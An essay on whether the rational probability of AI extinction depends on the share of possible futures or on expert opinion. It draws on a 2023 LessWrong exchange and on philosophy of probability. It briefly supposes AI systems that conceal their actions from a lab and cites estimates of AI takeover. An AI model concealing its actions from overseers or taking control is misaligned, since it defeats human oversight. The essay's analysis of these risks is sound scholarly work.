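# Does the rational probability of AI extinction depend on how many possible futures end in doom, or on what experts think?

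## What is the claim, and what was it a reply to?

Many researchers and forecasters think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they often give the probability as a percentage, known as p(doom). Their estimates range from a few percent to more than 90%. Nobody has observed a civilization that built machines more capable than itself, so there are no past cases to count, and people disagree about what to base the estimates on instead. Some hold that an estimate is right when it matches how likely extinction actually is, whatever anyone believes. Others would rely mainly on expert opinion. Others still doubt that such a young subject can support confident numbers, or any numbers at all.

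Most of this dispute appears in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long discussed reasoning and AI risk. On 30 April 2023 the user shminux asked there, in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities of extinction*, what could justify such confidence while AI alignment is still "pre-paradigmatic". AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose members do not yet share a theory, methods or standards of evidence. shminux wrote that alignment practitioners mostly agree their field is at this early stage, yet plenty of them confidently predict either doom or a fizzle.

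shminux sketched the reasoning on each side and admitted to caricaturing it. The pessimists argue that there are many separate ways to die, only one chance to get the technology right, and no step-by-step plan for doing so. The optimists regard AI as one more disruptive invention, and all the earlier ones brought a net benefit. shminux could see the logic in both. The puzzle was how either could make anyone very sure of a prediction with "neither empirical confirmation, nor sound science behind it". shminux preferred a more cautious default, which was to recognize the limits of one's own reasoning where hard data are missing, even without knowing where exactly the reasoning goes wrong.

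One answer objected to how shminux had framed the question. "If in fact most futures play out in ways that lead to human extinction", the answerer wrote, then a high estimate is correct or "rational", and if most futures do not, a low estimate is. The answerer added that this holds regardless of the consensus in any scientific field. The supporting material included a remark by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about the chorus of people who would deny doom in any world, and an argument from random arrangements of atoms. Another commenter soon objected that a great many doom outcomes could still have almost no probability in total.

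The question and the answer conflict less than they seem to. The answerer wrote as though shminux had proposed taking the probability from experts, but shminux had not. The worry would have stood even if every alignment researcher had agreed on 95%, because they would still have lacked a tested theory. If anything, shminux was complaining that people in the field were too sure of themselves. The answerer was right that a field's immaturity does not change how the future will go, but shminux had asked how much anyone can find out about the future, which the field's immaturity does affect.

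Four positions come up in the exchange. The answerer held the outcome-based view, that an estimate of AI extinction is right when it matches the share of possible futures that end in extinction. The answerer rejected the consensus-based view, which treats the balance of expert opinion as the main evidence that a rational estimate should follow, and nobody in the thread defended it. shminux argued for a limit on confidence, under which people can give numbers but not extreme ones while the science is this immature. Some people go further and refuse to give a number. No one in the thread went quite that far, but one commenter thought that a choice among five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", might work better than exact percentages. Another preferred to speak only conditionally, about what would follow "if we keep on with business as usual".

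### Credence, calibration and Bayes' rule

The commenter who preferred conditional statements also told shminux to drop the word "rationally" and ask how anyone could have well-calibrated strong probabilities. shminux replied that the word was deliberate and meant a person's best Bayesian estimate, formal or intuitive.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so someone who thinks rain is 20% likely tomorrow has a credence of 0.2 in it. A person is well calibrated if these numbers match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so nobody can score a single forecast of human extinction for it, and nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. People can check a forecaster's record elsewhere, which is why the commenter asked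 whether shminux had well-calibrated beliefs in other domains and had tested them. It is unclear how far a good record on elections or product launches carries over to a question like this one. Being well calibrated also takes fairly little knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a person can be perfectly calibrated by saying "30%" every morning, without knowing anything specific about the next day's weather.

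Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe a person's belief before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the probability of AI extinction at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then reports that its AI systems often conceal what they are doing, and this person judges the report twice as probable in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, which is a probability of about 33%.

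People can agree on this rule and still reach very different probabilities. A person who began at 1% and accepted the same ratio would rise only to about 2%. A skeptic might think laboratories would find concealment in either kind of world, and so assign a ratio of 1 and keep their original probability. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting point or the ratio, and people can reasonably dispute both in a field without agreed standards of evidence.

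### What p(doom) refers to

"Doom" can stand for several claims, so a probability of doom is only clear once we know which one is meant. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* separates extinction from two broader categories. The first is existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks that threaten either to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or to permanently and drastically destroy its chances of developing well. These include outcomes that people survive, such as an irrecoverable collapse or certain strange dystopias. The second is global catastrophic risks, which have no single precise definition but involve serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. If machines replaced humanity and counted as intelligent life from Earth, the first half of Bostrom's definition would not apply, and whether the event was an existential catastrophe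 would depend on how one judged the machines' future.

The size of the difference is easiest to see in one person's numbers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing on LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, had answered several versions of the question three days before shminux posted. In the post and the discussion under it he gave these estimates, where "most humans" means more than half and "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labor obsolete:

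| Outcome | Time limit or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | With realistic efforts to prevent it | 15% |
| AI takes over, counting later systems that AI itself builds | With realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| Most humans die, from a takeover or another cause | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
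| AI systems that humans build take over | With no effort to prevent it | About 50% |

Christiano could have given his p(doom) that week as either 20% or 46%. Neither figure is his probability of extinction, since most humans can die without everyone dying. He also wrote that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% on another without having learned anything in between.

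The date attached to an estimate matters as much as the outcome. One commenter on Christiano's post later gave 60% for doom but only 10% for extinction by 2050. These estimates are consistent, because doom may come after 2050 or leave people alive. Another commenter's estimate was conditional: a 95% or greater chance of disaster if attempts at governance proved inadequate. The commenter found it much harder to say whether they would, so the 95% cannot be compared directly with an unconditional estimate. Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, because it is hard to separate companies' voluntary measures from regulation, or to imagine that nobody would ever respond to the danger.

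*Varieties of doom*, an essay on the same theme, goes further and argues that lumping outcomes together also lumps together the threats that lead to them. It gives the example of being asked in 1900 for a p(doom) from the greenhouse effect, answering 20%, and then being told that industrial machinery must therefore be banned. The 20% does not settle whether to ban machinery, because what to do depends on how the harm would come about and how fast, and a single figure for doom includes neither.

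The LessWrong answer has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its author stated the principle in terms of human extinction, switched to "doom" halfway through, and then reported a personal p(doom) of a "fuzzy" 90% or more. It is unclear whether all of that 90% referred to extinction.

### How much evidence does a confident estimate need?

Another commenter in the thread used Bayes' rule to argue that 10% and 90% are closer together than they seem, because moving from 10% to 90% takes less evidence than moving from 0.01% to 1% or from 99% to 99.99%. A person who gives even a 10% chance to something that started out wildly improbable might look very strange, but would not look much stranger giving it 90%.

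The arithmetic is correct, though by a narrow margin. Going from 10% to 90% changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Going from 0.01% to 1% changes them from 1:9,999 to 1:99, a factor of 101. The last column of the table converts each factor into doublings, the number of independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 that would produce the same change. This count measures evidence on a logarithmic scale, where separate findings add up, which explains the commenter's term "log odds".

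| Change in credence | Odds before | Odds after | Likelihood ratio needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 33% | 1:4 | 1:2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 1:99 | 1:9 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 1:9 | 9:1 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 1:9,999 | 1:99 | 101 | 6.7 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 99:1 | 9,999:1 | 101 | 6.7 |

The commenter's broader conclusion, that going from 10% to 90% is not all that big a shift, does not follow. The odds must rise by a factor of 81, which is smaller than 101 but still large. That would take more than six findings like the concealment report, and they would have to be independent, so six articles about the same experiment would count as only one finding. The comparison also depends on where "negligible" begins. Someone who starts at 1% needs a factor of only 11 to reach 10%, much less than the 81 needed to go from there to 90%. The commenter seems to have recognized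 some of this, and worried about "proving too much". The commenter also suggested that many reported probabilities are closer to "vibe checks" than to the output of any Bayesian calculation. If so, the distance between two people's numbers may not measure a difference in evidence at all.

The step from 0.01% to 1% deserves more attention than the thread gave it, because 1% sounds modest but is a hundredfold increase. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a December 2025 post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticizes writers who give an implausible claim "just" a 1% chance, offer no substantial new evidence for it, and then build on the enormous stakes. The criticism is fair when someone had good reason to start at 0.01%, since an increase that large needs evidence to support it. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is about whether AI extinction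 belongs among the claims that start that low.

The arithmetic gives some support to shminux's point about extreme confidence. A person who starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99%, and 9,999 to reach 99.99%. It is hard to see where evidence strong enough for 99.99% would come from in a field with no tested theory. Moving from even odds to a 0.01% probability of extinction would take equally strong evidence in the other direction.

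But not everyone starts at even odds, and extreme credences are often sensible. Someone who buys one of ten million lottery tickets can be almost certain of losing without a scientific understanding of lottery machines, because the number of tickets and the fairness of the draw justify that starting point. Bayes' rule therefore allows extreme confidence about AI, but the confident person still has to explain what justifies their starting point.

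In reply to the log-odds argument, shminux conceded that estimates of 10%, 50% or 90% were all "not unreasonable" in a pre-paradigmatic field, and said that only greater confidence would go beyond what the field understands. The outcome-based answerer, whose estimate was a fuzzy 90% or more, had held back about 10% for humility and for the chance that the whole model was wrong, and knew of no informed person who was "very very very sure" of an unconditional prediction about the far future. So the two hardly disagreed about the number, but they did disagree about what would make a number right.

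But ignorance alone cannot justify the range from 10% to 90%. If a field's immaturity were enough to give every claim about the future a probability of at least 10%, then eleven mutually exclusive outcomes would each get at least 10%, and the total would exceed 100%. Anyone who keeps extinction in that range needs a reason specific to extinction for not starting it far lower or far higher.

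## What does "the fraction of possible futures" mean?

The outcome-based view seems to offer such a reason, namely that if most possible futures end in extinction, extinction deserves a high probability. But "most" has no clear meaning here without a way to compare one group of futures with another. Futures do not come in ready-made units that can be counted like marbles in a jar, and some may be far more likely than others.

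A fraction of futures therefore needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of possibilities a weight. No weight may be negative, and two sets that do not overlap must weigh as much together as they do separately. The fraction is then one weight divided by another:

P(doom) = m(doom futures) / m(all futures)

Here m stands for the measure. Counting is the simplest measure, because it gives every item on a list a weight of 1.

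The commenter who objected that many doom outcomes could have almost no probability in total was really objecting to counting. To see why, suppose there are exactly four possible endings:

| Ending | Weight if we count | Unequal weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and kills everyone | 1 | 0.02 |
| Someone uses AI to design a disease that kills everyone | 1 | 0.02 |
| AI-controlled weapons start a war that nobody survives | 1 | 0.01 |
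| Humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Fraction that ends in doom** | 3/4 = 75% | 0.05/1 = 5% |

The example shows that the number of ways to die doesn't determine the probability of extinction until each way has a weight. It doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because the weights are invented. Someone could just as easily give survival a weight of 0.05, which would make extinction 95% likely.

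Physicists also talk about "most" possibilities, and they can define what they mean. In *Chance and Determinism*, the philosopher Nina Emery gives the example of a gas in a box. Loosely speaking, the particles have far more ways to spread out evenly than to gather in one corner. Counting can't make this precise, because positions vary continuously and there are infinitely many arrangements of both kinds. Physicists instead use the Liouville measure, which spreads weight evenly over the particles' possible positions and momenta, and gives almost none to the arrangements with all the gas in one corner. Emery notes that a measure spread evenly over energy leads to incorrect predictions, so experiments give physicists a reason to prefer one measure to another, but nobody can test a measure over humanity's futures in the same way.

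Having a measure is also not enough to have a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that length, area and mass obey the same mathematical rules once we scale the total to 1, yet nobody thinks they are probabilities. So the outcome-based view also has to explain what its weights stand for. There are at least four possible answers, and the claim fares differently under each:

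| What the fraction is | Is it a fact about the world? | Could anyone know it? | The claim is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count of describable outcomes | No, only about a list | Yes, given the list | False |
| Physical chance | Yes, if such chances exist | Only very roughly, if at all | Substantive |
| The share of scenarios compatible with what we know | Philosophers disagree | As well as people can judge the evidence | Substantive if the evidence singles out a measure |
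| The speaker's own credence | Only about the speaker | Yes, roughly | Empty |

### A count of describable outcomes

The classical theory of probability, which the mathematicians Abraham de Moivre and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, defines the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all cases. This works well for dice. But Laplace required the cases to be "equally possible", and a bare count leaves out that requirement. A coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, but nobody should give each of these outcomes a probability of one third. Counting also has trouble with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, because it is unclear what the ten possibilities would be, six of which favor heads (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

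A count also changes when someone rewrites the list. Suppose we divide "humanity survives" into three endings, in which people ban advanced AI, keep it under tight control, or live alongside it as equals. There are now three doom endings and three survival endings, so the fraction drops from 75% to 50%, although nothing about the world has changed. If this were what "most futures" meant, a high estimate would be correct whenever the person writing the list had thought of more doom endings than survival endings. The claim is false on this reading. We could exclude such lists by counting only equally possible cases, but that would bring in the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favors one over another and has its own difficulties.

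### Physical chance

The answerer wrote about what happens "in fact", regardless of any consensus, which sounds more like a claim about chance. Chance is a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone believes. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, many philosophers think that an event can have a positive chance only if it happens in some possible future that shares our history up to now. On this reading, the possible futures are the ways the world could continue from its present state under the laws of nature, and the weight of each set of futures is its chance.

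On this reading, the outcome-based claim is substantive, because every expert could believe the chance of extinction was 1% and be wrong if it was actually 80%. The figure would need a date, though, because chances change over time. An event that has already happened has a chance of 1, even if it was once very unlikely. So the chance of extinction by 2100 may have been different in April 2023, when the answerer wrote, than it is today.

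It is much harder to see how anyone could find out the chance. Physicists can estimate the chance that a radium atom will decay by observing how often enormous numbers of similar atoms do. Humanity will develop advanced AI only once, and a coin tossed only once lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time, however biased it is. Even the outcome would be weak evidence about the chance. Suppose humanity survives, and the chance of extinction had been either 1% or 60%. Survival had a probability of 99% in the first case and 40% in the second, which is a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

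### If the world is deterministic

In a deterministic world, the exact present state and the laws of nature allow only one future, so the fraction of possible futures that end in extinction is either 0 or 1. Under the claim about "most futures", whether a high or a low estimate is correct then depends on whether humanity will die out. No estimate between 0 and 1 would match the fraction, including the answerer's own "fuzzy" 90%.

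Some philosophers, called compatibilists about chance, argue that there can be chances between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world. They hold fixed only the large-scale state of a system, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, and consider all the exact arrangements of particles that it allows. The chance of an outcome is the measure of the arrangements that lead to it. If a gas starts in one half of an empty box, some arrangements would keep it there, but their measure is tiny, so the gas will almost certainly expand.

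Someone might reply that this probability only describes our ignorance of the exact arrangement. Emery concedes that the success of such predictions does not rule this out, because reasonable credences can also guide predictions. The better argument is that the probabilities explain why nobody sees a gas shrink back into half of its box. What people know about a gas has no effect on how it behaves, so if a probability explains the behavior, it must be a fact about the world. Opponents answer that the exact starting arrangement and the laws explain what each gas does without any probability.

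If the compatibilists are right, the chance of extinction could be 30% or 90% even in a deterministic world. But nobody can trace every possible microscopic arrangement of the present world forward through a century of politics and engineering. It is also unclear how much of the present to hold fixed. Including the contents of every computer and brain in the description could change the fraction, and a complete description would bring it back to 0 or 1.

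The choice of measure matters little for a fair coin, because the starting conditions that make it land heads are so evenly mixed with those that make it land tails that any fairly natural measure gives about one half. The choice might also matter little for extinction if nearly every arrangement compatible with the present led to the same outcome, but nobody has shown that this is so.

### What quantum branches add

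Physics has not settled whether the world is deterministic. In orthodox quantum mechanics, some measurements have several possible results, and the system's earlier state does not determine which one occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats theories like this as the strongest kind of evidence that chances exist. But Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory, has deterministic laws and is designed to reproduce the same experimental frequencies.

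In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, so talk of a fraction of futures sounds almost literal. But the branches still need weights, which come from Born's rule, which squares a quantity called the amplitude. If the rule gives two possible results probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it predicts a 90:10 split in repeated experiments, whereas counting one branch for each result would predict 50:50. Some supporters of many-worlds try to derive these probabilities from the uncertainty of people inside the branches, without assuming any fundamental chances. Branching would provide many real futures, but supporters of the outcome-based view would still have to explain what the weights mean.

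Even if quantum events happen by chance, the probability of extinction could be close to 0 or 1. Each atom in a lump of radium decays by chance, yet the lump decays at a very predictable rate. In weather, by contrast, tiny differences in the starting state can grow into large ones. It is unclear whether the path to advanced AI is more like the weather, so that tiny quantum events could decide whether humanity survives, or more like the radium, so that nearly all quantum branches end the same way.

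### Human choices help to set the chance

The chance of AI extinction, unlike the decay rate of radium, depends partly on what laboratories, governments and voters do. Christiano, for example, estimated that a takeover by AI systems that humans build was more than three times as likely with no effort to prevent it as with realistic efforts.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% if governments restrict dangerous AI development and 40% if they do not, and there is an even chance that they will. The overall chance is then 22.5%. If governments impose the restrictions, it falls to 5%, though the earlier figure was correct at the time. But a government deciding whether to impose them has little use for the 22.5%, which averages over its own decision, and needs to compare the 5% with the 40%. This is also true in a deterministic world, because decisions there still affect what happens.

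Estimates can also affect the outcome, because people act on what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets a large sum on sleeping well and then lies awake because of the bet. Similarly, if governments came to believe that extinction was 90% likely, they might take precautions that made it much less likely. A consensus can therefore change the chance of extinction, but it does not make an estimate of that chance correct.

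### The share of scenarios compatible with what we know

"Possible futures" can also mean the scenarios that our evidence does not rule out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a theory of probability along these lines in the middle of the twentieth century. He defined the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h as

c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

This is the same kind of fraction as before, except that it leaves out every possibility that conflicts with the evidence. But two people can have the same evidence and still weigh the remaining possibilities differently.

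A standard illustration of Carnap's theory uses three objects that may or may not have some property. Suppose instead that three distant civilizations each build advanced AI, and each then either dies out or survives. There are eight possible combinations of fates. One option is to give all eight the same weight. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of extinctions (none, one, two or three) and then divide it among the combinations with that number. Now suppose astronomers discover that the first civilization died out:

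| | Equal weights | Carnap's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 combinations in which all three share the same fate | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Each of the 6 mixed combinations | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| All combinations in which the first dies out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All combinations in which the first and third die out | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Probability that the third dies out, given that the first did** | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With equal weights, the third civilization's probability of dying out stays at one half after the discovery. On Carnap's measure, it rises to two thirds. It seems reasonable to prefer a measure that lets people learn from experience, but infinitely many measures do. Carnap later accepted a range of them, which differ in how much the same evidence changes the probabilities.

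Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence can single out one measure. Timothy Williamson thinks we can sensibly ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence, and that the answer may be "very improbable" even when everyone is certain the hypothesis is true. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory of probability as degree of belief, said he could not perceive any such relations between evidence and hypotheses, and that other people disagreed about them. If Williamson is right, the outcome-based claim is substantive, because a person's estimate can fail to match what the evidence supports. However, the fraction would be a fact about our evidence, and humanity might survive even if that evidence strongly supported doom. If Ramsey is right, someone has to choose the measure, and whether "most futures end in extinction" is true depends on that choice.

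### The speaker's own credence

People may say that most futures end in doom only because they think doom is likely. They are then weighting the futures by their own credences. *Not Even Wrong*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that every p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, even though it sounds like a statement about the world.

A person's credence is fairly easy to find out, since they can report it. A traditional test is to ask what price they would consider fair for a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. The test works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect.

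The outcome-based claim is empty on this reading. "A high estimate is correct if most futures end in doom" would mean that a high estimate is correct if the speaker thinks doom is likely. Everyone's estimate would be correct, whether it was 1% or 99%. Laplace's definition has a similar problem, because being equally uncertain about several cases seems to be the same as giving them equal probability.

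Breaking one's credence into parts can still be useful. Someone who gives the three doom endings in the first table probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, which add up to 0.05, and thinks there are no others, cannot consistently report a p(doom) of 20%. The inconsistency does not show whether the 20% or the smaller numbers should change.

### "Probability is in the Mind"

The answerer quoted Yudkowsky in support, but Yudkowsky has argued against the idea that everyday probabilities are features of the world. In his 2008 essay *Probability is in the Mind*, he considers a coin that you know is biased, but not which way. He would have you give heads a probability of 0.5, even though you can be certain that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is not 0.5. He then imagines a machine whose coin flips come up heads half the time, and a robot that, unlike you, watches closely enough to predict each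 flip with 90% accuracy. In his view, the robot has more information than you do, but there is no "real probability" for either of you to get right.

Yudkowsky took this view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating what is in one's own mind as a property of the world. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes argues that probabilities need not correspond to any physical tendency. If "most futures" refers to a chance of extinction that exists regardless of what anyone knows, the outcome-based claim looks like an example of the mind projection fallacy.

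The robot example shows only that some probabilities depend on information. The robot can improve on 50% because there is more to learn about the flip. If orthodox quantum mechanics is right, no further information would improve a prediction about a single radium atom. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised quantum indeterminism as an objection and pointed out that it can affect large objects too.

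The disagreement about coins is narrower than it looks. Another commenter, explaining Jaynes's view, imagined a map of all the ways a coin could leave someone's hand, colored black where it would land heads and white where it would land tails. The colors are so finely mixed that any region we can pick out by measurement looks gray, and the shade of gray is the probability of heads. Compatibilists about chance use much the same picture, but they regard the shade as a fact about how coins behave, whereas Jaynes regarded it as a result of how little we have measured.

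The answerer appears to side with Yudkowsky and Jaynes. After giving the argument about random atoms, the answerer added that the uncertainty was "in the map and not the territory". On LessWrong, the map is a person's picture of the world and the territory is the world itself. This remark is hard to reconcile with a claim about chance, so the most charitable interpretation is that "most futures" means most of the scenarios compatible with what we know. An estimate could then be correct even if every expert disagreed with it, because the experts might all have misjudged the evidence. But the answerer also claimed that the estimate is independent of the state of the field, and on this interpretation it isn't, because alignment research is one of the main ways to learn which scenarios to rule out. While the field is immature, more scenarios remain, and the fraction depends more heavily on how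 someone weighs them.

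## Is a correct estimate the same as a rational one?

The answerer treated "correct" and "rational" as near synonyms. This is almost right if "most futures" means most of the scenarios compatible with what we know, because an estimate that matches that share is also the one the evidence supports. But if "most futures" refers to a chance, the two can differ. An estimate is accurate insofar as it is close to the truth or to the chance, and rational insofar as it fits the person's evidence.

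Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, and neither you nor a friend has seen it. You have no reason to favor either side, so your credence in heads is 0.5. Your friend feels lucky and has a credence of 0.9. The coin turns out to be heads, so your friend's estimate was more accurate, even though yours was the rational one.

The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With heads under the cup, your friend scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and you score 0.25. With tails, your friend would have scored 0.81 and you would still have scored 0.25. The two sides were equally likely on the evidence you both had, so your friend's expected score was 0.41, much worse than your 0.25. You can work out which credence to expect to be most accurate before anyone lifts the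 cup, even though you can't yet tell which is closest to the truth.

Your credence doesn't match the chance either. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that "what's past is no longer chancy". Once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0. You know that 0.5 is the wrong estimate of that chance, but it is still the reasonable credence to have.

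### The miners

People sometimes have to choose an action that they know isn't the best one, much as someone might settle on an estimate that they know doesn't match the chance. *Ifs and Oughts* (Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Flood water threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but that would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, the water half fills both shafts and kills only the miner who is lowest down. The last column below assumes that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

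| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if they are in B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, although they know this isn't actually the best action. Blocking the shaft that holds the miners would save all ten.

New evidence can change what the rescuers should do even if the miners stay where they are. Suppose the rescuers hear tapping and become 95% sure that the miners are in shaft A. They should then block shaft A, because doing so would result in only 0.5 expected deaths. Similarly, new evidence can change the rational estimate of the chance of extinction even if the chance itself stays the same.

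A lucky guess doesn't become rational by turning out to be correct. Vuko Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, imagines that the rescuers block shaft A without knowing where the miners are, and that all ten survive. Most people would still think the rescuers took an irresponsible risk. Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father. When Oedipus learned the truth, he judged that he had acted wrongly, even though his evidence had been misleading. So the facts do sometimes change how we judge an action. Estimates seem more like the miners case. A p(doom) of 90% taken from a horoscope would not become rational if humanity died out.

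The case also reveals a problem with the form of the outcome-based claim. Kolodny and MacFarlane observe that it seems natural to say "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A", and to say the same about shaft B. The miners are in one shaft or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of them, which is false. The answerer's claim has the same structure:

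- If most futures end in extinction, a high estimate is rational.
- If most futures do not end in extinction, a low estimate is rational.
- Therefore, the rational estimate is either high or low.

The conclusion leaves no room for an estimate in the middle, even for someone with no idea which kind of future is more common.

Andrić's solution to the miners puzzle works here too. Andrić accepts "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" only as a statement about what would be best, and denies that the rescuers ought to block the shaft while they don't know where the miners are. The answerer's statements are true if they are about which estimate would be accurate, but people who don't know what most futures are like can't use them as guidance.

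Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a more radical solution, which is to deny that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q", always holds. They also think that what someone ought to do depends on a body of information, which need not be that person's own. An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A can tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and seems to be disagreeing with them. If "ought" referred only to the rescuers' evidence, the adviser would be wrong. In another version, the adviser knows more than the rescuers about how the water will flow but still has no idea where the miners are. The question of how to account for such uses of "ought" is still open, and Ramiro Caso (2026) takes it up in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

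Arguments about p(doom) can involve a similar shift. An AI researcher who tells a newcomer that 5% is far too low may mean too low given what the researcher knows, but the newcomer may have reasoned well from less evidence.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

Lewis proposed a rule connecting rational credence to chance, which he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an outcome, such as a coin landing heads, and X is the statement that the chance of A is x. E is any other suitable evidence, C is a reasonable person's initial credence, and the vertical bar means "given". For example, if you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident that it will.

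The evidence E must be admissible, meaning that it is evidence about the outcome only because it is evidence about the chance. Lewis gives the example of a coin that has an off-center weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. This is good reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but someone who remained certain that it was fair should still be 50% confident of heads on the next toss. A report from a reliable witness who saw the toss is inadmissible, because it is evidence about the result itself. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives another example of inadmissible evidence, a crystal ball that shows the future. Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, but the original is enough for the cases here.

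People are rarely certain what the chance of an event is. When they are unsure, the principle implies that their credence should be the expected chance, which is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Lewis imagines someone who is 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. This person should be 62% confident of heads.

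The same calculation works for extinction, if extinction has a chance. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that the chance of doom is 90%, and a credence of 0.8 that it is 5%:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 18% + 4% = 22%

This person's p(doom) should be 22%, even though they are certain that the chance is not 22%. The table shows why they might still choose 22%. It lists the squared distance between each of three possible estimates and the chance, with the chance written as a number from 0 to 1.

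| Estimate | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 90% | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.723 | 0.145 |
| 22% | 0.029 | 0.462 | 0.116 |
| 90% | 0.723 | 0 | 0.578 |

An estimate of 22% is like blocking neither shaft. It can't be exactly right, but it avoids the worst errors and has the lowest expected penalty. This result depends on squaring the distances; with plain distances, 5% would do best. But scoring by plain distances rewards exaggeration, since someone who thought rain was 60% likely could expect the best score by claiming to be certain of it.

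The principle depends on what a person thinks the chance is. Lewis warns against replacing this with the actual chance. If a coin is in fact fair, your credence in heads would then have to be 50% "whether or not you think it is", which Lewis calls absurd. Yet the outcome-based claim requires this if "most futures" refers to a chance and "rational" has its usual meaning. People would have to match a chance that they may have no way to discover.

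### Two kinds of independence from consensus

The answerer said that the claim about most futures is "a fact independent of the public / consensus epistemic state" of any field. This is true of the chance of extinction, except where people's opinions affect what they do. But it doesn't follow that a rational estimate is independent of what experts think. A weather forecast gives people who hear it a reason to take an umbrella even though it doesn't cause rain.

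Under Lewis's Principal Principle, if you somehow knew that the chance of extinction was 90%, your credence should be 90% even if every expert said 1%. Lewis generally counts facts about the past, such as what experts have said so far, as admissible evidence, which can affect your credence only by affecting what you think the chance is. He compares this to a murder case, where finding the suspect's fingerprints on the trigger adds nothing once it is settled that the suspect fired the gun.

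But nobody knows the chance of extinction, so expert opinion still matters as evidence. Suppose a survey finds that most experts expect extinction, and the person whose p(doom) was 22% thinks this result is three times as probable if the chance of doom is 90% as it is if the chance is 5%. The odds in favor of the higher chance rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. The survey therefore raises the person's rational estimate to about 41%, without changing the actual chance of extinction.

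A likelihood ratio of 3 might be far too high. If experts would hold the same opinions whatever the chance of extinction was, the ratio would be 1 and the survey should not change our estimate. This helps explain what is right about Yudkowsky's remark on the chorus of deniers. If there would be some deniers in any case, their existence is not evidence either way. But the number of deniers and their arguments could still differ between safe worlds and doomed ones. The field's immaturity may also bring the ratio closer to 1, because experts without a tested theory may be less able to tell the two kinds of world apart.

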